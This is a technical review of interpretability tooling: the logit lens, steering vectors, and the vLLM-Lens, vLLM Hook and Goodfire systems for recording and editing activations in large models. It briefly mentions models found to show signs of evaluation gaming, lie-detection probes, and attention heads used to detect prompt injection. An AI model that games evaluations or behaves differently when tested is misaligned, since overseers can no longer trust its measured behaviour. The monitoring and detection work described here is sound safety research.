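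*Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* (Panickssery, 2023) gives an example with the prompt "The capital of Germany is". Words for "city" appear around layer 11 of the 32-layer model. "Berlin" appears at layer 19, and its probability rises from under 1% to 96% between layers 20 and 24.

The logit lens works because each block adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so directions tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. But as nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same output, and the lens would then show nonsense.

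The lens can also miss information that the model has. When GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in a text, the lens showed it as the top guess only in the last few layers, although the model must have kept some record of it before then. Training a correction for each layer can make the early layers easier to read.

Desai and colleagues, like Panickssery, decode the separate outputs of the attention block and the MLP. Each output is only one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, so the decoded result isn't a prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the projection of one layer's output direct logit attribution, and uses it to isolate that layer's contribution. Normalisation divides a vector by its own size, so (3, 4) and (0.03, 0.04) come out almost identical. If the software normalises an MLP's output by itself, a tiny contribution can therefore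 look as strong as a large one. Dividing by the size of the final residual stream instead keeps the contributions comparable.

### Recording every layer in one pass

The system has three stages:

1. **Wrap the layers.** DeepSpeed splits the model across the GPUs. A wrapper around each layer's components passes their inputs through as usual and keeps a copy of what they return.
2. **Generate the text.** At each step, the wrappers save the hidden state (the activation vector) of the newest token only.
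3. **Project to the vocabulary.** After the last token, the system multiplies the saved vectors by W_U in large batches.

The first stage doesn't need to gather activations as FlexModel does, because the wrappers sit outside the all-reduces. DeepSpeed's *Automatic Tensor Parallelism for HuggingFace Models* describes these all-reduces as coming after the attention block's output matrix and the layer's last matrix. Each GPU then has the full activation, so only one has to save it. DeepSpeed finds these matrices automatically in the model families it supports, which include Llama and Qwen3. The MLP's hidden values remain split across the GPUs, so this design doesn't give access to single neurons.

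Saving only the newest token's activations at each step works because earlier activations don't change as the text grows. With a KV cache, each step after the prompt processes just one token. Code that reprocessed and saved the whole text at every step would store 1,125,750 vectors per layer for a 1,500-token answer, rather than the 1,500 needed. Saving only the newest token leaves out all of the prompt except its last token, so a researcher who wants to see what happens at a name in the middle of the prompt would have to save the prompt's activations as well.

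Postponing the projection saves memory during generation. Llama 3.1 70B has a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a full set of logits takes nearly 16 times as much space as the vector that produced it. After generation, the software can project one batch of vectors at a time and keep only the few most probable tokens. It also needs to read the large matrix W_U just once per batch.

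### Memory for 1,500 tokens

The saved vectors for one type of activation, such as the MLP outputs, take up:

1,500 tokens × 80 layers × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes = 1.97 GB

Saving the attention, MLP and layer outputs therefore takes 5.9 GB. At 16 bits, the model's weights take up 35 GB on each GPU, leaving 13 GB for everything else. The saved outputs fit on one GPU, but the system would have to move them to main memory during much longer answers. If all four GPUs kept the same outputs, they would use 23.6 GB without storing any more information.

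The logits for the same three recordings would take about 92 GB. Desai and colleagues report that their design uses up to seven times less activation memory than their baseline.

### Adding a steering vector

The steering method follows Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They use multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a trait, such as flattering the user, and the other doesn't. For each question x, they run the model once with the answer that shows the trait, y₊, and once with the other answer, y₋. They record the activation a_L at the answer's label, for example "A" or "B", and average the differences:

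v_L = mean of [a_L(x, y₊) − a_L(x, y₋)]

To steer the model, they add this vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation at layer L. Desai and colleagues inject it after the layer's normalisation and before its MLP, which they found worked better than adding it before the normalisation. If h is the residual stream at that point, the layer's output becomes:

h + MLP(Norm(h) + αv_L)

The paper calls this residual-stream steering, but the vector is added only to the MLP's input, so only the MLP's response to it enters the residual stream. Adding αv_L directly to h would carry the vector past the MLP to all later layers. The same α can therefore have a very different effect in the two places.

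Every GPU must add the same vector to its copy of the MLP's input. In the small network from earlier, adding (0, 1) to the input (1, 2) gives (1, 3). GPU 0 then contributes 8 and GPU 1 contributes 5.5, for a correct output of 13.5. If only GPU 0 made the edit, GPU 1 would still contribute 4 and the output would be 12, which is wrong for both the original and the edited input.

Recording activations during steering is useful because the lens can show what an edit does in later layers. Panickssery mixed activations from "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette" into the prompt about Germany. When the edit was made at layer 14, the model answered "Paris", and the activations at layer 19 decoded to "France". The same edit at layer 13 didn't produce that answer.

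### The 41-fold speed gain

On Llama 3.1 8B, the system generates about 25 tokens a second while recording every layer. The baseline generates about 0.6 on the same hardware, so the system is about 41 times faster. But the 8B model's weights take only 16 GB and fit on one A6000, so this result is weak evidence of the speedup on models that need several GPUs. The speedup on the 70B model was not measured because the baseline ran out of memory.

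The baseline is also unusually slow because it runs the model again for each layer it reads. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so avoiding those extra runs could account for a factor of roughly 32 in the 41-fold difference. Desai and colleagues wrote the baseline themselves, reimplementing a toolkit by Wang (2025). *LogitLens4LLMs*, Wang's paper, describes hooks that capture results at four points in each layer with little overhead, and doesn't mention rerunning the model for every layer.

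A better baseline has existed since at least January 2021, when patrickvonplaten (2021), in *[Announcement] GenerationOutputs* announced that the Transformers library's `generate` function could return hidden states. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* shows that `generate` returns them for every generated token and layer and can use the KV cache. A researcher needs extra hooks to get the attention and MLP outputs separately, but no extra runs. A comparison with `generate` plus hooks would show how much the new system adds.

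### The other speed figures

The paper's abstract gives speeds of 20 to 100 tokens a second, but the speeds in its results table range only from 16.7 to 27.8. The paper also gives two different times for generating 1,500 tokens with the 70B model, 61.3 seconds in the table and 75 seconds in the text. Only the 75-second figure matches the stated speed of 20 tokens a second. One caption still contains a note to replace dummy values, so some of the printed numbers may not be measurements.

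Dividing the reported time per token by the number of layers reveals another problem. The figures below are for 500-token runs and use layer counts from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Model | Layers | Tokens per second | Milliseconds per token | Milliseconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 27.8 | 36 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 25.0 | 40 | 1.3 |
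| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 20.8 | 48 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 16.7 | 60 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 20.0 | 50 | 0.6 |

The four smaller models take about a millisecond per layer regardless of size, which suggests that fixed costs such as launching operations and communicating between GPUs take up most of that time. The 70B model has the largest layers but the shortest time per layer.

Its speed of 20 tokens a second is also close to a hardware limit. NVIDIA (2022) lists a memory bandwidth of 768 GB a second for the A6000. Reading 35 GB of 16-bit weights on each card therefore takes at least 46 milliseconds per token, which allows at most 22 tokens a second. At 20 tokens a second, each token takes 50 milliseconds, leaving about 4 milliseconds for 160 all-reduces and everything else. The cards' fast direct links connect them only in pairs.

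Quantized weights would raise the limit, but would not explain why each layer's fixed overhead is lower than in the 4B model. At a millisecond per layer, the 70B model would generate about 12 tokens a second. That would still be fast enough for many experiments, but anyone planning a large one should time the system first.

### Steering slopes by layer

Desai and colleagues measure steering with Tan and colleagues' steerability slope. The model's propensity for a trait is the logit difference between the answer that shows the trait and the other answer. They fit a straight line to this propensity at multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. With a slope of 0.7, raising the multiplier from 0 to 1.5 adds 1.05 to the logit difference. If the unsteered model gave the trait's answer a 38% chance against the other answer, steering would raise this to about 63%.

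| Model | Layers in the model | Steered layer | Mean slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 35 | 0.68 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 62 | 0.07 | 0.180 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 35 | 0.72 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 35 | 0.55 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 35 | 0.49 | 0.019 |

The first two rows can't be right, because Llama 3.1 8B has no layer 35 or 62. They may belong to the 70B model, which has both. The caption describes separate results for each dataset, but the table doesn't label the datasets, so two rows could both be for layer 35 of the same model. Until the table is corrected, it provides no usable evidence about the 8B model.

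The paper calls layer 35 a middle layer, which is true of the 70B model and roughly true of Qwen3 32B, but in Qwen3 14B that layer is close to the end. The shared layer number therefore doesn't show that the three models are easiest to steer at the same relative depth.

The result for the 70B model is more believable. Steering before layer 20 had almost no effect, and steering at layer 25 had less effect than at layer 35. Tan and colleagues searched all the layers of two older models and chose layer 13 of Llama 2 7B and layer 21 of Qwen 1.5 14B, which are also near the middle.

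The paper also reports that raising the propensity by 0.3 takes a steering multiplier of about 0.35 at layer 35 and 4 to 6.5 at deeper layers. The larger multipliers are far outside the tested range, and Desai and colleagues report that the effect levels off above 1.5. Steering a deep layer might therefore never raise the propensity by 0.3, whatever the multiplier.

Slopes are also hard to compare between layers because they depend on the vector's length. Doubling the vector and halving the multiplier makes the same edit but doubles the slope. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) adds that a slope over this range can't distinguish a larger possible effect from the same effect at a smaller dose. Scaling the vectors to the same length and testing a wider range of multipliers would help with both problems.

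An average slope can hide prompts on which steering backfires. If three quarters of prompts had a slope of 1.2 and the rest had −0.72, the mean would still be 0.72. Tan and colleagues found that in many of their datasets, almost half of the inputs moved in the wrong direction. Some of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled "A" or "B", even though they balanced the labels when making the vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the share of inputs that steering pushes the wrong way, and that measurement would be a useful addition to the 70B results.

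Desai and colleagues' system works only at inference, so it can add a vector computed from recorded activations but can't fit a trainable intervention.

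## Interventions inside the vLLM serving engine: vLLM-Lens and vLLM Hook

At 20 tokens a second, Desai and colleagues' system would take about 14 hours to write 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, one after another. vLLM can be much faster because it processes many requests at once and spends less time launching operations on the GPU. Both optimizations interfere with ordinary hooks, but two plugins, vLLM-Lens from the UK AI Security Institute and vLLM Hook from IBM, make interventions possible inside vLLM.

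### Continuous batching

Before each forward pass, vLLM chooses which requests to run. Under this scheme, called continuous batching, a new request can join as soon as there is room, and a finished one leaves without waiting for the others. One pass may process the whole prompt of a new request and only the newest token from each of several older ones. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* explains that vLLM joins all these tokens into a single long sequence and uses attention masks to keep each request from attending to the others.

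A hook on a layer in vLLM receives a tensor with one row per token and no separate axis for prompts. Code written for the Transformers library can therefore give wrong results without raising an error. For example, `output[:, 4]` selects the fifth token of every prompt in Transformers, but in vLLM it selects the fifth number in every token's vector, for every request in the batch.

Row numbers also change from pass to pass. vLLM may split a long prompt into chunks. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, token 3,000 would be in row 952 of the second pass, or in a later row if other requests come first.

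### Separate processes and CUDA graphs

When vLLM runs a model on several GPUs, it starts a worker process for each one. Each worker loads its own shard of the model and waits for instructions from the main process, so the researcher's script has no model object to attach a hook to. A plugin has to create its hooks inside the workers and send the workers any vectors the hooks need.

CUDA graphs are a bigger obstacle. PyTorch normally launches the many GPU operations in a forward pass one at a time from Python. The engine can instead record these operations once as a CUDA graph and replay them with much less launch overhead, as LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes. In SGLang, another serving engine, using a CUDA graph for the whole pass over the prompt made that pass 1.93 times as fast.

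vLLM makes its recordings at startup, for a fixed set of batch sizes. Each one has fixed tensor shapes and memory addresses. If a pass has 11 tokens and the nearest recording is for 16, vLLM adds five rows of padding.

vLLM runs no Python when it replays a graph, so a hook attached after the graph was recorded never runs during replay, and the model gives its normal output without an error. A hook attached before recording runs once, while the graph is being recorded, and its GPU operations become part of the graph. Each replay then repeats whichever branch of an `if` statement the hook took during recording and reads from the same memory addresses, even if the original tensor is gone. *PreFT* (2026), which describes a finetuning method that edits activations while the model processes the prompt, warns of such stale results.

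vLLM's `--enforce-eager` setting turns CUDA graphs off so that ordinary hooks run, but this can slow generation considerably. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, steered one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with several tools and compared the average time between tokens with that of plain vLLM. It rose by 154% with NNsight and by 443% with TransformerLens, neither of which used CUDA graphs. Blum and colleagues' own system, which records the edit as part of the graph, added 1.2%. They attribute the gap to CUDA graphs, but TransformerLens also lacks vLLM's other optimisations, so its figure probably overstates the effect of the graphs alone.

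### How vLLM-Lens edits the right request

Alan Cooney developed vLLM-Lens at the UK AI Security Institute. PyPI (2026) dates version 1.0.0 to March 2026 and version 1.1.0 to 14 April. The developers wanted to study models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, in which Read and colleagues had found signs of evaluation gaming or awareness. They found that other tools didn't support these models or ran them too slowly.

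The researcher adds the intervention to an ordinary vLLM request. To steer layer 50 and record layer 60, the settings look roughly like this:

```python
SamplingParams(max_tokens=200, extra_args={
    "output_residual_stream": [60],
    "apply_steering_vectors": [SteeringVector(
        activations=vector, layer_indices=[50],
        scale=2.0, norm_match=False)],
})
```

A further argument, `position_indices`, limits the edit to chosen tokens. The documentation for *vLLM-Lens* describes three stages:

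1. The plugin takes these arguments out of the request, sets up PyTorch hooks in the workers if they aren't there yet, and sends the steering vectors to the workers.
2. During each forward pass, the hooks look up which rows belong to which request. vLLM keeps a list of request names and a list called `query_start_loc`, which gives the row where each request's tokens begin. The hooks steer or record only the rows of requests that asked for it.
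3. When a request finishes, the plugin collects its recorded activations from the workers and returns them with the text. It first removes surplus activations, because vLLM's scheduler often runs a little past the last token it needs.

Suppose request A has a five-token prompt, request B has a three-token prompt, and only B uses steering. The first pass has eight rows, with boundaries at 0, 5 and 8. B is second on the list, so its tokens are in rows 5, 6 and 7.

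| Pass | Tokens from A | Tokens from B | Boundaries | Rows to steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: both prompts | 5 | 3 | 0, 5, 8 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 2: one new token each | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3: A has finished | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

If the hook always edited row 1, it would steer A's prompt in the first pass and miss B's new token in the third. If it edited every row, it would steer both requests, and A would no longer be an unsteered comparison.

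### Steering on every rank, recording on one

vLLM-Lens works on the residual stream after the all-reduce, so with tensor parallelism every GPU has the same eight rows at full width. As in Desai and colleagues' system, these copies have to stay identical, so vLLM-Lens adds the steering vector on every GPU. This doesn't count the vector more than once, because no later all-reduce sums the copies of the residual stream.

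Recording doesn't affect the rest of the run, so vLLM-Lens saves only the copy on tensor-parallel rank 0. If the model also uses pipeline parallelism, each group of layers has its own rank 0, and vLLM-Lens saves the copy from the group that contains the chosen layer.

A researcher who extended the plugin to record sliced activations, such as an MLP's hidden values, would have to save them from every rank.

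### The speed of vLLM-Lens

The developers tested vLLM-Lens on a single GPU with OPT-30B, an older model from Meta. They generated 1,000 completions of prompts from the Alpaca dataset and recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than plain vLLM with no recording, but much faster than the other tools:

| Compared with | vLLM-Lens was faster by a factor of |
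|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 |
| NNsight 0.6.3, running on vLLM | 10.6 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

Part of the 20% slowdown may come from losing CUDA graphs, since vLLM-Lens uses ordinary PyTorch hooks. The resulting launch overhead matters less in a 30-billion-parameter model than in a small one because each GPU operation takes longer.

NNsight on vLLM was slower than the Transformers library, which is odd because vLLM is normally much faster. The developers think the main cause was problems that NNsight's maintainers were already fixing. In a provisional test, the improved NNsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU, but 1.9 times slower on four GPUs with tensor parallelism. NNsight has had several releases since 0.6.3, so the factor of 10.6 is probably out of date.

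The other two comparisons also have weaknesses. vLLM chooses its own batch size, but for the Transformers library and TransformerLens, the developers started with batches of 512 and halved them until the run fitted in memory. A library with room for 250 prompts would therefore have run only 128 at a time. The developers also ran the tests on the Isambard cluster, where they had tuned vLLM-Lens, and they acknowledge that this may favour it. But they expect its advantage to be larger in realistic audits, where some requests in a batch need steering, some need probes and others need neither.

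A second test ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-play samples. It used models of up to about a trillion parameters, on machines with four H100s each.

| Model | Time | H100s used | Machines (one pipeline stage each) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 min 58 s | 2 | 1 | 27 billion |
| GPT OSS 120B | 1 min 56 s | 4 | 1 | 120 billion |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 min 22 s | 16 | 4 | 671 billion |
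| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 5 min 43 s | 20 | 5 | 745 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4 min 26 s | 16 | 4 | 1 trillion |

The Kimi K2.5 run took just over twice as long as the Gemma run but used eight times as many GPUs, for a total of 71 GPU-minutes compared with 4 for Gemma. A study could still repeat a run of this size many times. GLM-5 took longer than Kimi K2.5 even with more GPUs. GLM-5 was stored at 8 bits per weight, while most of Kimi K2.5's weights take 4.

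These runs show that vLLM-Lens works on models split across machines, but not how much faster it is than other tools in that setting. The developers couldn't compare it with NNsight on several machines because NNsight ran out of memory with more than 100 samples, even on small models. The task only read activations, so it didn't test the speed of steering.

### vLLM Hook's configuration files

IBM designed vLLM Hook mainly for companies that want to monitor or adjust a model already in service. The researcher first finds the relevant layers, heads or vectors outside vLLM, then lists them in a JSON configuration file. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B that specifies the queries of 41 attention heads at the last token only. Other users of the same model can reuse the file.

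In the plugin's terminology, reading activations is "passive programming" and changing them is "active programming". Version 1 has three workers, which are pieces of code that vLLM adds to its worker processes. One records hidden states, another records attention queries and keys, and the third steers the model. The steering settings include a method, a coefficient, layers and a vector, and a single request can override them.

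The 41 heads help detect prompt injection, in which text the model is supposed to process, such as a web page, contains instructions from an attacker. These heads normally attend strongly to the user's instruction. If their attention to it falls, the text may contain an attack.

vLLM Hook can't simply read this attention from memory. vLLM uses FlashAttention, a fast method that works through the keys in blocks and never writes the full attention pattern to the GPU's main memory. The plugin instead saves the queries and keys, and a separate function called an analyzer recomputes the attention of the chosen heads after the run. This is enough for monitoring, but changing the recomputed attention has no effect on the model's answer.

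vLLM also has its own way to save hidden states. It uses a dummy draft model, whose layers store the hidden states in the same paged memory system as the KV cache, according to vLLM. IBM's *vLLM.hook* found that its plugin gave numerically equivalent results without the extra GPU memory, and was faster when the user needed only the last token.

### How version 1 keeps the CUDA graphs

The earlier version of vLLM Hook relied on PyTorch hooks. Version 1, from November 2026, puts the recording or steering operation into the CUDA graph by default. The plugin reserves fixed GPU memory buffers before vLLM captures the graph. The graph performs the same operations at the same addresses on every pass, and the plugin only has to change the buffers' contents. To record values, the plugin chooses which rows to save before each pass and copies the saved values out afterwards.

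*PreFT* uses the same approach for edits, with a mask that marks the rows to change. In the first pass of the two-request example, the mask would be (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and the recorded operation would be:

new activation = old activation + mask × steering vector

In the second pass the mask would be (0, 1). The operation stays the same, so the graph can still replay it. Padding rows get a zero, and an all-zero mask turns steering off.

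Even an edit that depends on the model's own activations can work this way. One application in Blum and colleagues' system compares each token's activation at layer 12 with a stored vector. If they are similar enough, it adds a vector at layers 15 to 23 to encourage refusal. In NNsight, a researcher could write this as an `if` statement. In Blum and colleagues' system, the operation at layer 12 writes its yes-or-no result to GPU memory, and the later operations read it from there, so the decision needs no Python.

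Version 1 of vLLM Hook requires vLLM's newer Model Runner V2, the part of the engine that prepares inputs and runs the model. When vLLM introduced the runner in *Model Runner V2*, it didn't yet support Qwen3.5 or LoRA modules, so anyone planning to use the plugin should check that the current version supports their model.

### vLLM Hook's overhead

Ko and colleagues describe version 1's slowdown as small but give no figure. The published measurements are for the earlier version and differ greatly.

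In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) ran Microsoft's Phi-3-mini with steering in 2.712 seconds, compared with 2.672 seconds for vLLM without steering and 25.122 seconds for steering in the Transformers library. Detecting prompt injection on Granite 3.1 8B added about 1%, while a separate check by a language model added 9%.

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, tested the plugin on a server that received one request a second. The median time to the first token rose from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds, depending on the model, and each later token took five to eight times as long. (They describe the first delay as 10 to 15 times the baseline, but a model that started at 34 milliseconds can have slowed by a factor of at most 7.4.)

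Much of the difference comes from the amount of data copied to the CPU. Yu and colleagues recorded the hidden states of every layer, and the plugin made the GPU wait while it copied each one. Steering copies nothing to the CPU, and the detector needs data from only a few heads. The loss of CUDA graphs should also have slowed Ko and Chen's steering, but the difference was only 1.5%, which suggests that their plain vLLM run may not have used them either.

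A small overhead is plausible for version 1, because Blum and colleagues' system also keeps edits inside the CUDA graph, and it reduced throughput by 1.84% on average across nine applications and four models. They tested it with tensor parallelism, splitting each model across two A100s, or eight for the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large. Recording every layer would still be slower than steering one, even with CUDA graphs, because the recorded data has to leave the GPU.

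### vLLM Hook on several GPUs

Tensor parallelism splits queries and keys across GPUs by head, so vLLM Hook can't save them all from rank 0, the way vLLM-Lens saves the residual stream. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) applies vLLM Hook's method to a 35-billion-parameter model split across two H100s. Each GPU saved the queries and keys of its own heads, and the researchers joined the two halves after the run.

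Joining the keys needs more care in models with grouped-query attention. If there are more GPUs than key heads, several GPUs hold copies of the same head, so joining every piece would repeat that head.

Ko and colleagues' code for version 1 also identifies which tensor-parallel shard each worker holds. They report no tests on models that need several machines, so there is much better evidence that vLLM-Lens works on models the size of GLM-5.

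### Activation patching in each tool

vLLM-Lens can patch the residual stream, although its built-in edit only adds vectors. Suppose the activation at one layer and token is (1, 2) on the corrupted prompt and (3, 1) on the clean prompt. A researcher can record both, subtract them to get (2, −1), and add this difference to the corrupted run at a scale of 1. The result is (3, 1), the same as if the tool had replaced the activation, apart from rounding errors. The `norm_match` option should be off, because it would rescale the difference.

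This works for one layer at a time. If an earlier patch has already changed the activation at the second layer from (1, 2) to (2, 2), adding the stored difference gives (4, 1) instead of (3, 1). The researcher would have to record the activation again with the first patch in place.

Continuous batching suits patching because each patch can be a separate request with its own vector. A map of 80 layers and 15 positions needs 1,200 patches, which vLLM groups into batches automatically. Prefix caching should be off so that vLLM doesn't reuse keys and values from an unedited run. vLLM can return log-probabilities for the most likely next tokens. If these include both "Mary" and "John", the difference between their log-probabilities equals their logit difference.

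vLLM-Lens can't patch single heads, neurons or MLP outputs without changes to its source code. The developers say the code is small enough for a coding agent to add such hooks. NNsight's vLLM backend is the more natural choice for edits inside a layer.

vLLM Hook's standard steering worker doesn't offer patching, and the settings that Ko and colleagues list for it don't include token positions. A researcher can write a custom worker that uses PyTorch hooks to replace activations, but those hooks run only with CUDA graphs off.

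A custom worker also has to account for how vLLM stores the residual stream. In many models, vLLM passes it between layers as two tensors that it hasn't yet added together. *PreFT* adds them before computing its edit. The split makes little difference for steering, because adding a vector to either tensor changes the sum correctly. But a worker that replaces the residual stream with a clean activation has to write the activation to one tensor and set the other to zero. For example, suppose the residual stream is (1, 2), stored as (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the worker overwrites only the first tensor with the clean activation (3, 1), the sum becomes (4, 2).

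## Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model: Goodfire and Kimi K2 Thinking

vLLM-Lens returns activations together with each request's text, which works well for a few thousand prompts. Some interpretability methods need activations from billions of tokens. In February 2026, Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, described how it had collected that many from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. Goodfire used them to train a sparse autoencoder, then steered the model with what the autoencoder had learned.

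### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each of a model's activations by combining a few directions, called features. It has many more features than an activation has numbers. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as slang or a programming language.

One common type, TopK, works as follows, in the form given by *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which applies it to models of single cells:

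h = W_enc(x − μ) + b

z = h with all but the k largest values set to zero

x̂ = W_dec z + μ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the activation, μ is the average activation in the training data, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction.

Suppose an activation is (3, 5) and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If we leave out μ and b and use the same directions in the encoder, the features' scores are 3, 5 and 5.8. With k = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the third feature, and the reconstruction is 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64). The squared error is 0.36. Training adjusts the directions to reduce this error over the whole dataset.

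Each token position supplies one training example per layer, as *DLM-Scope* (2026) explains. The autoencoder needs many examples partly because it is large. With 50,000 features at Kimi's width of 7,168, it would have about 700 million parameters. It also needs a lot of text to learn rare concepts. A concept that comes up once in a million tokens appears about five times in 5 million tokens and 3,000 times in 3 billion.

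According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, tens of millions of tokens are enough to train autoencoders on smaller models, but a model of Kimi's size needs billions. Other researchers have used far fewer on fairly large models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 5 million activations per model, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) used 500 million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire doesn't compare autoencoders trained on different amounts of data, so its choice of 3 billion tokens is a judgement about what would be useful, not a measured minimum.

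### Prefill, decode and chunked prefill

A serving engine answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the prompt, passing many tokens through each layer together. In decode, it generates the answer, adding one token per request in each pass. Prefill is much faster per token because the GPU can apply the weights to thousands of tokens each time it reads them.

Goodfire needed only prefill, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A researcher can feed a finished answer to the model as if it were a prompt and get the same activations as during generation, apart from rounding errors. A 2,000-token text then takes one or a few forward passes instead of about 2,000. If the text includes the model's own answers, the researcher has to generate them first, but an unmodified engine can do that at full speed.

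In chunked prefill, the engine splits a long prompt into pieces and processes them in successive passes, which limits the memory each pass needs. Later pieces use the keys and values stored in the KV cache from earlier ones, so splitting the prompt doesn't change what the model computes.

Goodfire modified its own copy (a fork) of the SGLang engine because it judged that SGLang would need smaller changes than vLLM. Goodfire left out support for CUDA graphs because they mainly speed up decode.

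### Reading the residual stream after the all-reduce

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists 61 layers, nearly all of which have 384 experts. In each of these layers, the router selects eight experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. The weights take up 594 GB, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*. Goodfire split them across eight GPUs with tensor parallelism.

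Goodfire's code copies the residual stream after the GPUs have summed their contributions to the MLP output and added the result to the stream. As with vLLM-Lens, the code can therefore save the vector from one GPU without gathering anything from the others.

The drawback is that the dataset contains no hidden values from inside the experts. Each expert has 2,048 hidden values, or 256 per GPU if tensor parallelism splits every expert evenly.

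### Moving activations to disk without stopping the model

FlexModel's tests showed how much a model can slow down when it has to wait for activations to reach the CPU. Goodfire's code lets the model continue while other parts of the program move the data:

1. **Copy within the GPU.** The code copies the activations into a staging buffer, a block of GPU memory that it reserved in advance. The model can then reuse the original memory and start the next layer.
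2. **Leave a record.** The code adds a small record to a ring buffer, a queue of fixed size that reuses its slots. The record says where the copy is and which tokens it belongs to, and includes a CUDA event, a marker that shows when the GPU has finished copying.
3. **Transfer to the CPU.** A second thread waits for the event, then copies the activations into pinned CPU memory.
4. **Write to disk.** Another thread sorts the activations by document, compresses them and writes them to disk in batches.

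Without the event in step 2, the second thread could read the staging buffer too early. PyTorch can return from a copy command before the GPU has carried it out, so the buffer might still hold activations from an earlier batch. Those activations would have plausible shapes and values but belong to the wrong text.

One layer produces a modest amount of data. At 2 bytes per number, each token's activation takes 14,336 bytes, so a batch of 8,192 tokens takes 117 MB, which a 64 GB-per-second link can transfer in about 2 milliseconds. The model needs almost 600 milliseconds to process that batch at Goodfire's reported speed of 14,000 tokens a second, so a direct transfer to pinned memory might have slowed the model little by itself. Compression and disk writes take longer and vary more, so separating them from the model probably matters most.

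The buffers can absorb only short delays. If the disk writes activations more slowly on average than the model produces them, the buffers eventually fill up, and the model has to wait or the program loses activations. Saving one layer produces about 200 MB a second before compression, which a fast disk can keep up with, but saving all 61 would produce 12 GB a second.

### Matching each activation to its token

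Like vLLM, SGLang joins tokens from different requests into one long sequence. Suppose document A has five tokens, document B has three, and the engine processes at most four tokens per pass:

| Pass | Rows | Document | Positions in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–3 | A | 0–3 |
| 2 | 0 | A | 4 |
| 2 | 1–3 | B | 0–2 |

The writing thread needs two facts about each piece: the row where it starts in the batch and the position where it starts in its document. It can then calculate each token's position:

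position = start in document + (row − first row of the piece)

Row 0 of the second pass is at position 4 + (0 − 0) = 4 of document A. Row 3 is at position 0 + (3 − 1) = 2 of document B. The thread labels each piece with its document and positions so later programs can join the two parts of A.

Goodfire warns that SGLang fields such as `seq_lens` mean different things in prefill and decode, so code that works in one phase can mislabel tokens in the other.

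An error in these labels wouldn't affect the autoencoder's training loss, because the autoencoder treats every activation as a separate example and ignores its position. The error would appear when researchers tried to name the features, which they usually do by looking at the tokens on which each feature is strongest. If every label were off by one, they would be looking at the neighbouring tokens. They could catch this before an overnight run by passing a few short documents through the model one at a time and comparing the saved vectors.

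### Checking the reported figures

Goodfire collected activations at one layer for 3 billion tokens. Its main figures are consistent with one another:

| Quantity | Goodfire's figure | Calculated from the other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | about 33 TB, compressed | 43 TB uncompressed, at 2 bytes per number |
| Time on one eight-GPU machine | not given | 60 hours, at 14,000 tokens a second |
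| Time on ten machines | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Time at 100 tokens a second | over a year | 347 days |

Compression would have reduced the size by about 23%, which is plausible for 16-bit activations. Eight copies would have taken 344 TB uncompressed, so the storage figure also suggests that Goodfire stored only one.

The speed is plausible too. PyTorch's *TorchSpec* describes a system that other developers used to collect activations from Kimi K2.5, which has the same width as K2 Thinking. They processed 6 billion tokens and trained a small model on the activations in a total of 1,500 H200 GPU-hours. If half of the GPUs ran Kimi, as in their recommended setup, each group of eight GPUs running Kimi processed about 18,000 tokens a second.

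It is less clear how much Goodfire's engineering improved on the alternatives. Goodfire says that "a more naive approach" on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week, which works out at about 500 tokens a second per machine, or 28 times slower than its own system. But it doesn't describe that approach or say that anyone timed it. It also doesn't report how fast its SGLang fork runs with collection turned off, so we can't tell how much saving the activations slows it down.

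### Steering with the learned features

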